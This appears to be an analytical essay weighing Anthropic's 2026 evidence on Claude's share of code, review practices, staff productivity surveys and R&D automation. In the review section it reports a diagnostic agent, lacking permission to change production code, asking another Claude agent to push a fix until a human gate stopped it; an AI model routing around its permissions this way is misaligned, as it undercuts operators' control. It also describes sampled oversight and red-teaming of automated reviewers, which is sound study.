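The whole rise may also be real, meaning the average engineer did merge 45 times as many lines. In that case the link between lines and useful work has probably weakened, since people can't read five times as much code as they did a few months earlier. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that Anthropic stresses in the filing that the figure measures code volume, not an equal gain in engineering productivity. TecStudio nevertheless calls it productivity in the headline.

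The autumn figures do help show who typed the remaining lines. Anthropic put Claude's share of contributions in September at more than 90%. If that share applies to the same code, up to a tenth of the 45, or 4.5 times an engineer's entire output in 2024, did not come from Claude. Engineers had largely stopped typing code by then, so they are not the source of that much of it. Either Claude's real share was well above 90%, or most of the remainder was generated files and lines that the attribution system missed. The same is probably true, to a lesser degree, of the 1.6 in the spring.

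## Whether the code is good and whether review keeps up

In the June essay, Favaro and Clark set two tests for good code: whether it does its job, and whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. They consider the evidence on the first clear. On the second, they report a gap that is closing fast.

### How a Claude judge scores a session

According to the essay, Anthropic's staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the hardest tasks. The essay also charts how often Claude Code sessions succeed on four kinds of task, from trivial to open-ended. Open-ended tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. On the most open-ended work, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

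One such task arose when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

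Claude also judges whether a session succeeded. A session counts as a success if Claude Code clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections. This is strict in one way, since a long session with a single correction fails. But the judgment covers only the session itself, so a session still counts as a success if its code breaks three weeks later.

The score also depends on how closely people check Claude's work, because an engineer who only skims the result makes no corrections. As staff run more agents at once, they have less time to check each one, and that alone could raise the success rate and lower the rate of corrections. The judge should catch some of these cases because it also has to decide whether Claude clearly succeeded. However, the judge is another copy of Claude, so it may miss the same mistakes Claude missed while working.

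Anthropic warns that changes in workload can affect the rates in the short term. Staff may have learned which problems to give Claude and how to describe them, which would raise the rate, although people also tend to hand over harder problems as a model improves. These effects are probably too small to explain a rise from 26% to 76%, but they are a reason to trust the trend more than the exact rates.

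The level also depends heavily on the definition of success, as Anthropic's study of customers' Claude Code sessions shows. A model read each session's record and judged whether the person had achieved what they set out to do. "Verified" success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Among people in software jobs, 34% of the sessions that changed any code were verified successes, while 89% were at least partly successful. Neither number is comparable with the 76%, which uses a third criterion. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't see whether anyone later used the code or threw it away.

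### Whether another engineer can build on it

The evidence for the second test is opinion. Favaro and Clark write that staff don't fully agree, but that many believe Claude's code was worse than human-written code at Anthropic in late 2025 and is about as good now. They expect it to be better within the year. They cite no poll, so "many" could mean most of the engineers or a vocal minority. A shorter version of the claim, set apart from the main text, omits the disagreement and states parity as fact.

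Anthropic's engineers are well placed to judge Claude's code because they work with it and with human-written code every day. But they often know which code Claude wrote, and they work for the company that sells Claude, both of which could bias their judgment. A blind comparison, in which engineers extended code without knowing who wrote it, would be better evidence.

Even that would miss some problems, because maintainability takes time to show. An engineer can find out in minutes whether a program passes its tests, but a confusing structure causes trouble only when someone has to change the code, perhaps a year later. Most of Claude's code at Anthropic was only months old in June 2026 because output had risen so steeply.

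People may also lose track of how their own systems work. One employee quoted in the essay described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person's remark. Clear code would only partly solve the problem, because people usually remember why a program works the way it does if they wrote it, but may never have known if they only approved it.

A later project shows more specifically where Claude's code can fall short. In 2026 Anthropic built its own replacement for Git, the standard tool for storing a codebase and its history. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the work. Anthropic used "adversarial review", in which a model looks for flaws in a piece of work, and found it very effective but sometimes "myopic". Skilled engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of the system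 to deal with hypothetical concerns. Over-engineered code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. Anthropic published this account in October, four months after the parity claim, so its engineers were still improving on Claude's choices, at least on questions of design.

### What the automated reviewer catches

In a retrospective study, Anthropic examined the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on its chat service, claude.ai. It found that its automated Claude reviewer, had it checked every change, would have stopped roughly one in three of these bugs from reaching production.

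This was a hard test, because all of those bugs had already got past the checks in use at the time. Favaro and Clark describe the engineers who wrote the code as among the best in the world at building such systems. The study is therefore good evidence that Claude can find mistakes that skilled people miss. It doesn't show how many mistakes Claude makes in its own code, or how often it notices them. The essay also doesn't give the number of incidents or the rate of false alarms.

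Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the review agents can draw on a memory of past incidents. That helps in daily work, but it could have made the test easier by giving away some of the answers, since the test used past incidents. Neither Clinton nor the essay mentions whether Anthropic withheld those records.

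Catching a third of the serious bugs would also not offset the growth in code. If engineers merge eight times as much code with the same number of serious bugs per line, they produce eight times as many bugs. Removing a third leaves more than five times as many as in 2024. To keep incidents level, Claude would have to write much cleaner code than people did, or other checks would have to catch most of the rest. A count of incidents over time would show whether they stayed level, but the essay doesn't include one.

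After Anthropic introduced the automated reviewer, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. InfoQ (2026) reported that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. If the findings were as sound as that suggests, human reviewers had been letting through many changes that deserved a comment. But the 1% figure covers only false alarms, not bugs that the automated reviewer missed.

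InfoQ also reported that the reviewer found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. That is fewer than 7.5 issues per thousand lines in the large changes and more than ten in the small ones. Large changes may contain more routine code, or the reviewer may miss more issues in them, which would matter a good deal because larger changes account for part of the rise in output.

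In spring 2026, one bug got past all of these checks. Customers had been complaining that Claude Code was getting worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traced the complaints to three changes. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default for how long Claude reasons and instructed it to write less. The third change, released on 26 March, was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices.

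The faulty change passed several human and automated reviews, automated tests and a trial by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments inside the company helped to hide it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. When the company later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty pull requests again, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Better models may catch some of the bugs that reviews now miss, although this is a single case. Anthropic didn't say whether Claude or a person wrote the faulty change, so the episode is evidence only about the checks.

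Several weeks of internal testing showed no sign that the instruction to write less did any harm. A broader set of tests, run after the complaints, found a 3% drop in performance that the earlier, narrower tests had missed.

### From human review to sampling

By March 2026, code output per engineer at Anthropic had tripled in a year and human review had become a bottleneck. A much smaller increase can have the same effect. At Salesforce, code volume grew by about 30%, but pull requests regularly passed 20 files and 1,000 lines, and reviews got slower, according to *Scaling Code Reviews* (Appajodu and Boyapati). In June, Fiona Fung, who manages Anthropic's Claude Code team, said on a podcast that "coding is no longer the bottleneck", according to *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026).

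Anthropic responded by having people review less of the code. Clinton says the company sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for code that is regulated or truly critical. For the rest, several agents each check a change for one narrow kind of problem, and Claude can approve and merge it. People then check a sample of these approvals, weighted toward the riskier ones. Each new automated reviewer starts with a trial period in which it can only post comments for a person to approve, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past it.

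This affects what the June figures mean. In March, Anthropic still described approval as a human decision, so a person had accepted each merged line. Under the system Clinton describes, a line that no one has read can reach production. Clinton repeats the 80% and eightfold figures but doesn't give the share of changes that people still review, so it is unclear how many of the lines merged in May were read by a person.

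It must apply to a large part of the code merged in the autumn. In an October post on its new source control system, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. The higher number seems to be a peak, because Willison describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day in early September and 30,401 on the 9th. If a person spent ten minutes on each of 30,000 changes, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, or a full working day for more than 600 people.

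Code can stay as good with less human review. Clinton points out that human reviewers have always let security bugs through, and an agent that reads every line may well do better than a tired colleague who skims. He cites Intercom, a software company that automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled, while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. That is encouraging, but Intercom may have chosen its safest changes for automatic approval, so the result may not hold for a company that automatically approves most of its changes.

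Clinton writes that a human review gate also stopped an attempted fix by one of Anthropic's own agents. The agent's job was to diagnose failures, and it had no permission to change production code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. Clinton says he learned from this to restrict what agents can reach instead of relying on their instructions.

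### From review to testing

With less human review to delay changes, automated testing became the next limit. Continuous integration (CI) is the system that builds the software and runs its tests whenever someone proposes a change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI*, from September 2026, reports that the company's number of CI jobs grew 25-fold in six months. Its engineers patched the test-selection service three times before they found a lasting solution.

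Test selection saves time by running only the tests for the parts of the software that a change could affect. Galbraith (2026) explains in *CI is changing* that Anthropic's system couldn't keep up with the new volume, so the company often reran tests it didn't need. Galbraith's company, Depot, sells CI services and has an interest in the problem being widespread, but he names two other software companies, Linear and Lindy, that ran into it. Linear cut its waiting time to about five minutes while running four times as many tests.

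Testing capacity is easier to expand than human review, because a company can buy more machines and improve the software that runs on them. Anthropic's October post lists source control, builds and CI as the remaining limits, all of them infrastructure. This progress depends on good tests, though. If Claude misunderstands what an engineer wants, it can write the wrong program and a test which that program passes.

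### Who does the repairs

Michael Webster argues in *AI Works, Pull Requests Don't* that huge AI-written changes overload reviewers and leave lasting technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts and muddle that slow later changes. On this view, Anthropic's later repair work will offset part of the eightfold rise.

Some early survey evidence is consistent with this. Google Cloud's 2024 DORA report on software delivery, cited by TechInformed, linked a 25% increase in AI adoption with a 7.2% fall in release stability and a 1.5% fall in how much teams delivered. These are correlations, and teams that adopted AI quickly may have differed in other ways. The report also predates Claude Code, so it can't show what happens when an agent tests its own work and a second agent reviews it.

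The reply to Webster is that models can also do the repairs. At an Anthropic event in May, the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, demonstrated a bot called Robobun that tries to reproduce every bug users report (InfoQ, 2026). It writes a test for the bug and proposes a fix only if the test fails on the old version and passes on the new one. According to Clinton, Claude responds to alerts at Anthropic by reading the logs and finding the cause, and sometimes it writes the fix. Claude can also do migrations, in which a company replaces an outdated method throughout its code, in days. For these migrations, security teams previously had to ask other departments for help over several quarters.

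Anthropic's customer data seem to support this reply, since the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. But the number of those sessions still rose if customers ran more than about 1.75 times as many sessions overall in April as in October. The share also fell partly because people were using Claude Code more for other things, such as data analysis and writing documents.

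The reply is convincing for bugs that a test can reproduce, because a model can confirm its own fix. It is weaker for design debt, because code can be hard to follow and still pass every test. According to InfoQ, a speaker at the same event said that design quality and security review lag because results there are hard to verify, and that Anthropic was training its models to handle them.

Both of the June figures count rewritten lines as new work, so repairs also raise them. Part of any rise could therefore come from code that needed more repair.

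## How much faster the staff work

Engineers also plan, discuss, review and wait, and a coding agent may not speed up any of that. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the time taken by the unchanged parts of a process limits how much faster the whole can get.

Suppose an engineer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week (40%) on coding, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. Coding then takes two hours and the other work still takes 24, so the week's work takes 26 hours. The engineer is 40/26, or about 1.54, times as fast. In general, if coding is a share *p* of the job and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

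| Share of the job spent coding | Speed of the whole job if coding is 8 times faster | Speed if coding took no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.11 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.33 | 5 |

The overall speedup depends far more on the share of time spent coding than on how much faster coding gets. If coding takes 40% of the time, making it 45 times faster instead of eight times faster raises the overall speedup only from 1.54 times to 1.64 times. The share is also hard to estimate. Kwa uses 50%, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and says he is quite uncertain.

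Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law themselves. They describe a bottleneck in code review and a surge in ideas, tools and simulations at Anthropic, far more than the company can pursue.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic's eightfold figure is for the amount of code, though the calculation above treats it as a coding speed. An engineer who does the same mix of work 1.54 times as fast merges only 1.54 times as much code. Even if coding were instant, that engineer could merge at most 1.67 times as much without changing the mix. So Anthropic's engineers must have changed the mix, and now produce much more code for each hour of planning or discussion.

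Suppose the engineer still spends 16 hours a week on coding and 24 on everything else. The 16 hours now yield eight times as much code, and the rest of the work is the same as before. How much more productive is the engineer? METR (2026), in a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, distinguishes three measures of uplift, which is how much more people get done with AI than they would without it:

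- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster the engineer could do a typical week's work from before AI. In this example it is 1.54.
- Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the present week's work would take without AI. The code alone would take 128 hours, so the week would take 152 hours, or 3.8 times as long.
- Uplift in value is how much more the engineer's work is worth.

METR shows that uplift in value should lie between the other two measures if people know what AI speeds up and spend their time where it is most useful. The engineer could have done the old mix of work 1.54 times as fast, so the new mix should be worth at least 1.54 times as much as the old one. But nobody would have chosen to write so much code when it took 128 hours, so valuing the code at 128 hours overstates its value.

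The gap between the bounds widens as AI gets better at one kind of task. In METR's example, an engineer writes documents and pull requests. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from an hour to half an hour, uplift is 33% on old tasks and 50% on new ones. If it cuts the time from five hours to one, the figures are 67% and 200%.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind this ranking. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, Toby Ord criticized the paper's assumptions about how people value different mixes of work. Cunningham and Whitfill acknowledged the simplifications but replied that the main result holds under broader assumptions. In practice, people may also be wrong about where AI helps them, or use it because they enjoy it, and uplift in value could then fall below the lower bound.

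Kwa estimates the uplift in value with the Cobb-Douglas formula, which is standard in economics. It multiplies the amount of code, raised to the power β, by the amount of other work, raised to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. Each addition of code therefore adds less value than the last unless the other work grows too. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, value rises by a factor of 8^β, which is 2.3 if coding was 40% of the job and 2.83 if it was 50%.

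The formula assumes that code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Kwa also tried stricter and looser assumptions, and the overall gain stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. If other work were a tight bottleneck, engineers would shift their time toward it, so merging eight times as much code would require coding to be about 23 times faster. They would then gain from the hours this freed. If code were a good substitute for other work, they would spend most of their time coding, and a coding speedup of less than five times would be enough.

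The estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code. It falls further, to between 1.84 and 2.08, after also correcting for wordier code. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. According to Favaro and Clark, the poll asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI model, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". The median answer was around four times as much.

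Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the exact meaning of the question, and because METR has found developers overestimating their gains. It still considers the overall claim plausible and believes that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

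Anthropic had asked a similar question in August 2025, when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). On average, those surveyed said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They estimated that a year earlier these figures had been 28% and 20%. Only 14% thought Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

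The staff's self-reported speedup rose from 1.2 times in August 2024 to 1.5 times a year later and 4 times in March 2026. The surveys are not fully comparable. The 2024 and 2025 figures are averages, while the 2026 figure is a median and covers only research teams. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the 2025 questionnaire, also had people choose from ranges such as "0-20% more done in the same time". Still, these differences are unlikely to account for the rise from 1.5 to 4.

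Lines merged per engineer tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, close to the 2.7-fold rise in self-reported productivity. Both may reflect the same real improvement. But people may also judge their productivity by how much they see themselves produce, in which case the poll shares many of the line count's faults and doesn't independently confirm it.

In the 2025 study, staff reported the smallest gains in design and planning, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or understand its code.

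### Four meanings of "four times as productive"

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, points out that "productivity uplift" can mean at least four things. Suppose a team of ten people all work like the engineer above. They spend 40% of their time coding, as they did before AI, but produce eight times as much code, and Claude writes 90% of the lines.

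| Meaning | What it asks | Answer for this team |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster would everyone have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are now? | 2.3 |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times as many people, without AI, would be as productive as the team is now? | 5.5 |
| Current work acceleration | How many times as long would last week's work have taken without AI? | 3.8 |
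| Fraction of work done by AIs | What share of the work do AIs do? (Here, the share of lines) | 90% |

The 2.3 comes from Kwa's formula and the 3.8 from the hours in the earlier example. The 5.5 depends on how well a larger team works together. Extra people have to divide the work and keep one another informed, so a team of 20 usually does less than twice the work of a team of ten. If each doubling of the team raised its output by 40%, the company would need about 55 people to match ten who work 2.3 times as fast.

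The fraction of work done by AIs is the hardest measure to convert into a speed. Redwood Research warns that if Claude does 90% of the work, the serial labor acceleration is far less than tenfold, even though people do only a tenth of the work. In its example, a 90% share corresponds to an acceleration of 2.3 times.

A reader of Redwood Research's post objected that current work acceleration and the fraction of work done by AIs both leave out how AI changes which work a company does. This is a good reason to prefer serial labor acceleration, which compares the value of two ways of working even if people choose different tasks in each. The reader thought this measure was also imperfect, because very fast people without AI would still write less code than people with it and do more of other things. That difference makes the measure hard to picture, but it is still valid because it compares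 the value of all their work.

The example shows how Anthropic's staff could honestly answer "about four times" when their serial labor acceleration was much lower, if they imagined doing last week's work by hand. In a report on its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys do think this way.

The phrase about projects people would have worked on "regardless" should partly reduce this problem. Without AI, a researcher might have studied the same question but run three analyses instead of thirty, so most of the tasks in the project exist only because of Claude.

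### The case for about 1.55 times

Redwood Research estimated the serial labor acceleration from Anthropic's models at about 1.55 times, and at about 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It described this as a guess with low confidence and low precision, and thought it very unlikely that the true figure was four times.

One reason was its impression that Anthropic employees who understood the question and had thought about it in some detail would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4. It also gave the poll little weight because Anthropic had published almost nothing about it, not even the question or how long people spent answering it. The company later added details in section 2.3.5 of the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the report on that model's abilities and risks.

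Redwood Research also said that a true fourfold acceleration would cut its median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding from four years to about 1.3 years. A change that large calls for better evidence than a quick poll, though it doesn't make the fourfold figure false.

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is also for serial labor acceleration, so it differs from Redwood Research's estimate of the same quantity. Timing explains little of the difference. Redwood Research wrote in April and Kwa used second-quarter output, but his simple formula gives 2.4 even for the first quarter, when output was 5.8 times the 2024 level.

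The main disagreement is over how valuable the extra code is. In a comment that Kwa published with his note, his colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Engineers would then be producing closer to 2.5 times as much useful code, and Kwa's formula would give an uplift of about 1.6, almost the same as Redwood Research's guess. Rush agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single metric.

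Nobody outside Anthropic can settle how much faster its staff work, because that would require examining the code and how staff spend their time. On present evidence, a serial labor acceleration of 1.5 to 2.5 fits the line counts better than 4 does. For the acceleration to reach 4, Claude would also have to speed up much of the work that isn't coding.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

To estimate the effect of AI, people have to imagine how their week would have gone without it. They more easily remember tasks that used to take days and now take an hour than meetings that still take an hour.

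New tasks can distort a reported speedup even if the numbers are correct. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a working week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI had no effect on the other 90% of the week, the academic could truthfully report a 3.9-fold speedup, even though the website might barely matter.

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more value they produced, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

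Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Seven respondents answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong developers had been in an earlier experiment.

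In that experiment, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They did 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and when allowed AI they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, writing longer code or taking on extra projects could not make AI look more productive.

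Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had forecast a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists one of 38%.

The slowdown is out of date, because the tools the developers used were much weaker than the agents of 2026. The gap between their perceived and measured speed is more relevant. They thought their tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff had made the same error in March 2026, their fourfold estimate would correspond to a true figure of about 2.7.

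Anthropic's staff wouldn't necessarily misjudge their speed by exactly as much as the developers in METR's trial did. Fewer than half of those developers had used Cursor before, while Anthropic's staff use Claude Code constantly. Anthropic also argued in its 2025 study that the conditions under which METR found AI unhelpful, such as large codebases that the developer knows well, match the tasks its staff choose not to give to Claude. Such practice would make people faster without necessarily making them better at estimating the speedup.

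METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less. The confidence intervals both include no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

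METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. Time had also become difficult to measure, since developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

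An outside reanalysis of the same data, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), looked for larger gains. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on the tasks where developers expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. These are far below anything Anthropic's staff reported. But the data omit the tasks that developers never submitted, which were probably the ones where AI helped most. The trial also predates the use of Mythos Preview at Anthropic, so it can't rule out a large speedup there in 2026.

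### Work that nobody would have done otherwise

In April 2026, Claude shipped 800-odd fixes for errors in an API, an interface through which programs send one another requests. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives them as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, such as "long-deferred cleanup". Estimates of how much faster the staff work therefore depend heavily on how they count such work.

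If the engineer spent all of April on the fixes, and they count as four years of work, the engineer was 48 times as productive as usual. If only work that Anthropic would have done anyway counts, the fixes add nothing to the engineer's productivity. Neither answer is satisfactory, because nobody was going to spend four years on these errors, but a thousandfold drop in errors is a real improvement. That drop is also better evidence of useful work than a count of lines of code.

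A fairer measure of the fixes is how much engineering time Anthropic would have given up to get them. It had not assigned an engineer to spend four years on them, so it presumably valued them less than the other work an engineer could do in that time. It did let an engineer spend part of April on them, so it presumably expected them to be worth at least that much time. The fixes may be a mild case of what METR calls a "Cadillac task", a job that people take on only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would once have taken.

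The choice can change the figure for a whole team. Suppose the engineer belongs to a team of ten, and the other nine, whose work AI doesn't speed up, do nine months of ordinary work in one month. If the fixes count as 48 months, the team has done 57 months of work in ten person-months, an uplift of 5.7. If Anthropic would have given up only six months of an engineer's time for the fixes, the total is 15 months and the uplift is 1.5. A real estimate to replace the six months would depend on how often the errors occurred and how much trouble they caused, but the essay gives only the factor by which they fell.

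## How much of the research Claude does

Writing code is only one part of testing an idea about AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) from the research organization GovAI, describes four activities in AI R&D: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. The paper treats writing and debugging code as part of designing experiments, so Anthropic's line counts cover little of the other three activities. The June essay also describes three tests of Claude's research work: pursuing a fixed goal, working on an open question, and picking the next step in someone else's investigation.

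### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The rewritten code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

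These multiples make the recent gains look larger than they are in minutes saved. If the original code takes 100 minutes, a threefold speedup cuts that to 33 minutes, a fourfold speedup to 25, and a 52-fold speedup to just under two. Opus 4's threefold speedup had therefore already removed two-thirds of the running time. But the last minutes are usually the hardest to remove, so going from 33 minutes to two still takes much more skill.

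Anthropic warns in a footnote that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speedup. Its engineers have presumably spent years tuning the code that trains Claude itself, so Claude would have much less room to speed it up. The results are more reliable for comparing models with each other, since they all had the same task, than for comparing Claude with people. Anthropic reports how long a person needs to reach a fourfold speedup, but not how much of a speedup that person would achieve in a week, or how long Claude worked.

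Favaro and Clark call Claude "superhuman" at this kind of work. That seems fair for the task they set, where Claude could tell at once whether a change had helped. Researchers seldom get such quick, clear feedback.

### An open problem in AI safety

In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of a project in which Claude agents worked on the unsolved problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may face the same problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again.

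The score is the share of a performance gap that a method closes. The gap runs from how well the weak supervisor does alone to how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the top of the gap is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has closed half the gap.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. In the example above, closing 23% of the gap means getting 64.6% of questions right, and closing 97% means getting 79.4% right. Two people working 40-hour weeks put in 80 hours a week, so the agents had about ten times as much working time. The people might have closed much more of the gap in ten weeks. But the agents' computing power cost only about $22.50 an hour, so Anthropic could easily afford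 to give them that much time.

Favaro and Clark acknowledge that the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have found something that works only on the models and data they were using, a common way for research to fail. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The rubric helped a lot, because agents that can score every attempt can try many ideas and keep whatever works. The project is good evidence that Claude can design and run experiments when it has a score to aim for, but it is no evidence that Claude would have picked this problem.

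### Choosing the next step

The last test comes closer to measuring judgment. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating something open-ended, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher made a choice that sent the session off course for a while. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

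Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. With a sample of 129 moments, the margin of error on the 64% figure is about eight percentage points either way.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had done badly, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. To check the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those cases, so it doesn't always favor Claude. This result also gives a rough idea of how Claude would do on an ordinary mix of decisions.

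If one in ten of a researcher's choices is a detour and the rest are strong, a model that beats 64% of detours and 20% of strong choices would have the better suggestion about 24% of the time (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). It would have the better suggestion more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's choices were detours. Real choices aren't all clearly one or the other, but Anthropic's researchers would have to be going wrong most of the time for Claude to be the better guide overall. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion if researchers could tell when they were about to go wrong.

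Another weakness of the test is that nobody carried out Claude's suggestions, so the judge knew where the researcher's choice had led but had to guess where Claude's would have led. Anthropic calls the result "an early signal" and uses the human choice mainly as a fixed baseline for comparing models. On that reading, the useful finding is the rise from 51% to 64% in about five months.

### How Anthropic measures the work Claude leads

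All three tests measure what Claude can do under conditions Anthropic set. In September 2026, the company introduced the R&D Automation Index to show how much of Anthropic's actual work Claude does.

The scale behind the index comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI argued that forecasters rely too much on trends that are easy to measure, instead of on how close AI is to doing AI research. Economists usually track automation by breaking jobs into tasks, and the US government's O\*NET database lists the tasks in each occupation. Epoch AI made a similar list for AI companies, with more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

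Anthropic labels the levels AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI plays no part in the work. At the next levels, it assists people and then collaborates with them. At AL4, AI leads and does most of the work, while a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises. At AL5, AI works without human involvement.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model R&D tasks. It grouped the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task and what part AI played. A separate Claude read the findings and assigned a level on the scale.

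By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so it was a collaborator but not the leader on roughly two-thirds. None of the work was fully autonomous.

The result that nothing was fully autonomous fits other findings. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's regular work, including planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its own staff. The best models scored 65% on average. A model at that level can do much of a job but needs someone to catch what it gets wrong.

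The 26% is less certain than a count of lines because it depends on how Claude interprets the records. Agents log everything they do, while a researcher may decide the direction of a project in conversation without recording it, so Claude could easily overestimate its own contribution. A model may also tend to rate its own work highly, and using a second copy as the rater doesn't remove a bias that both copies share.

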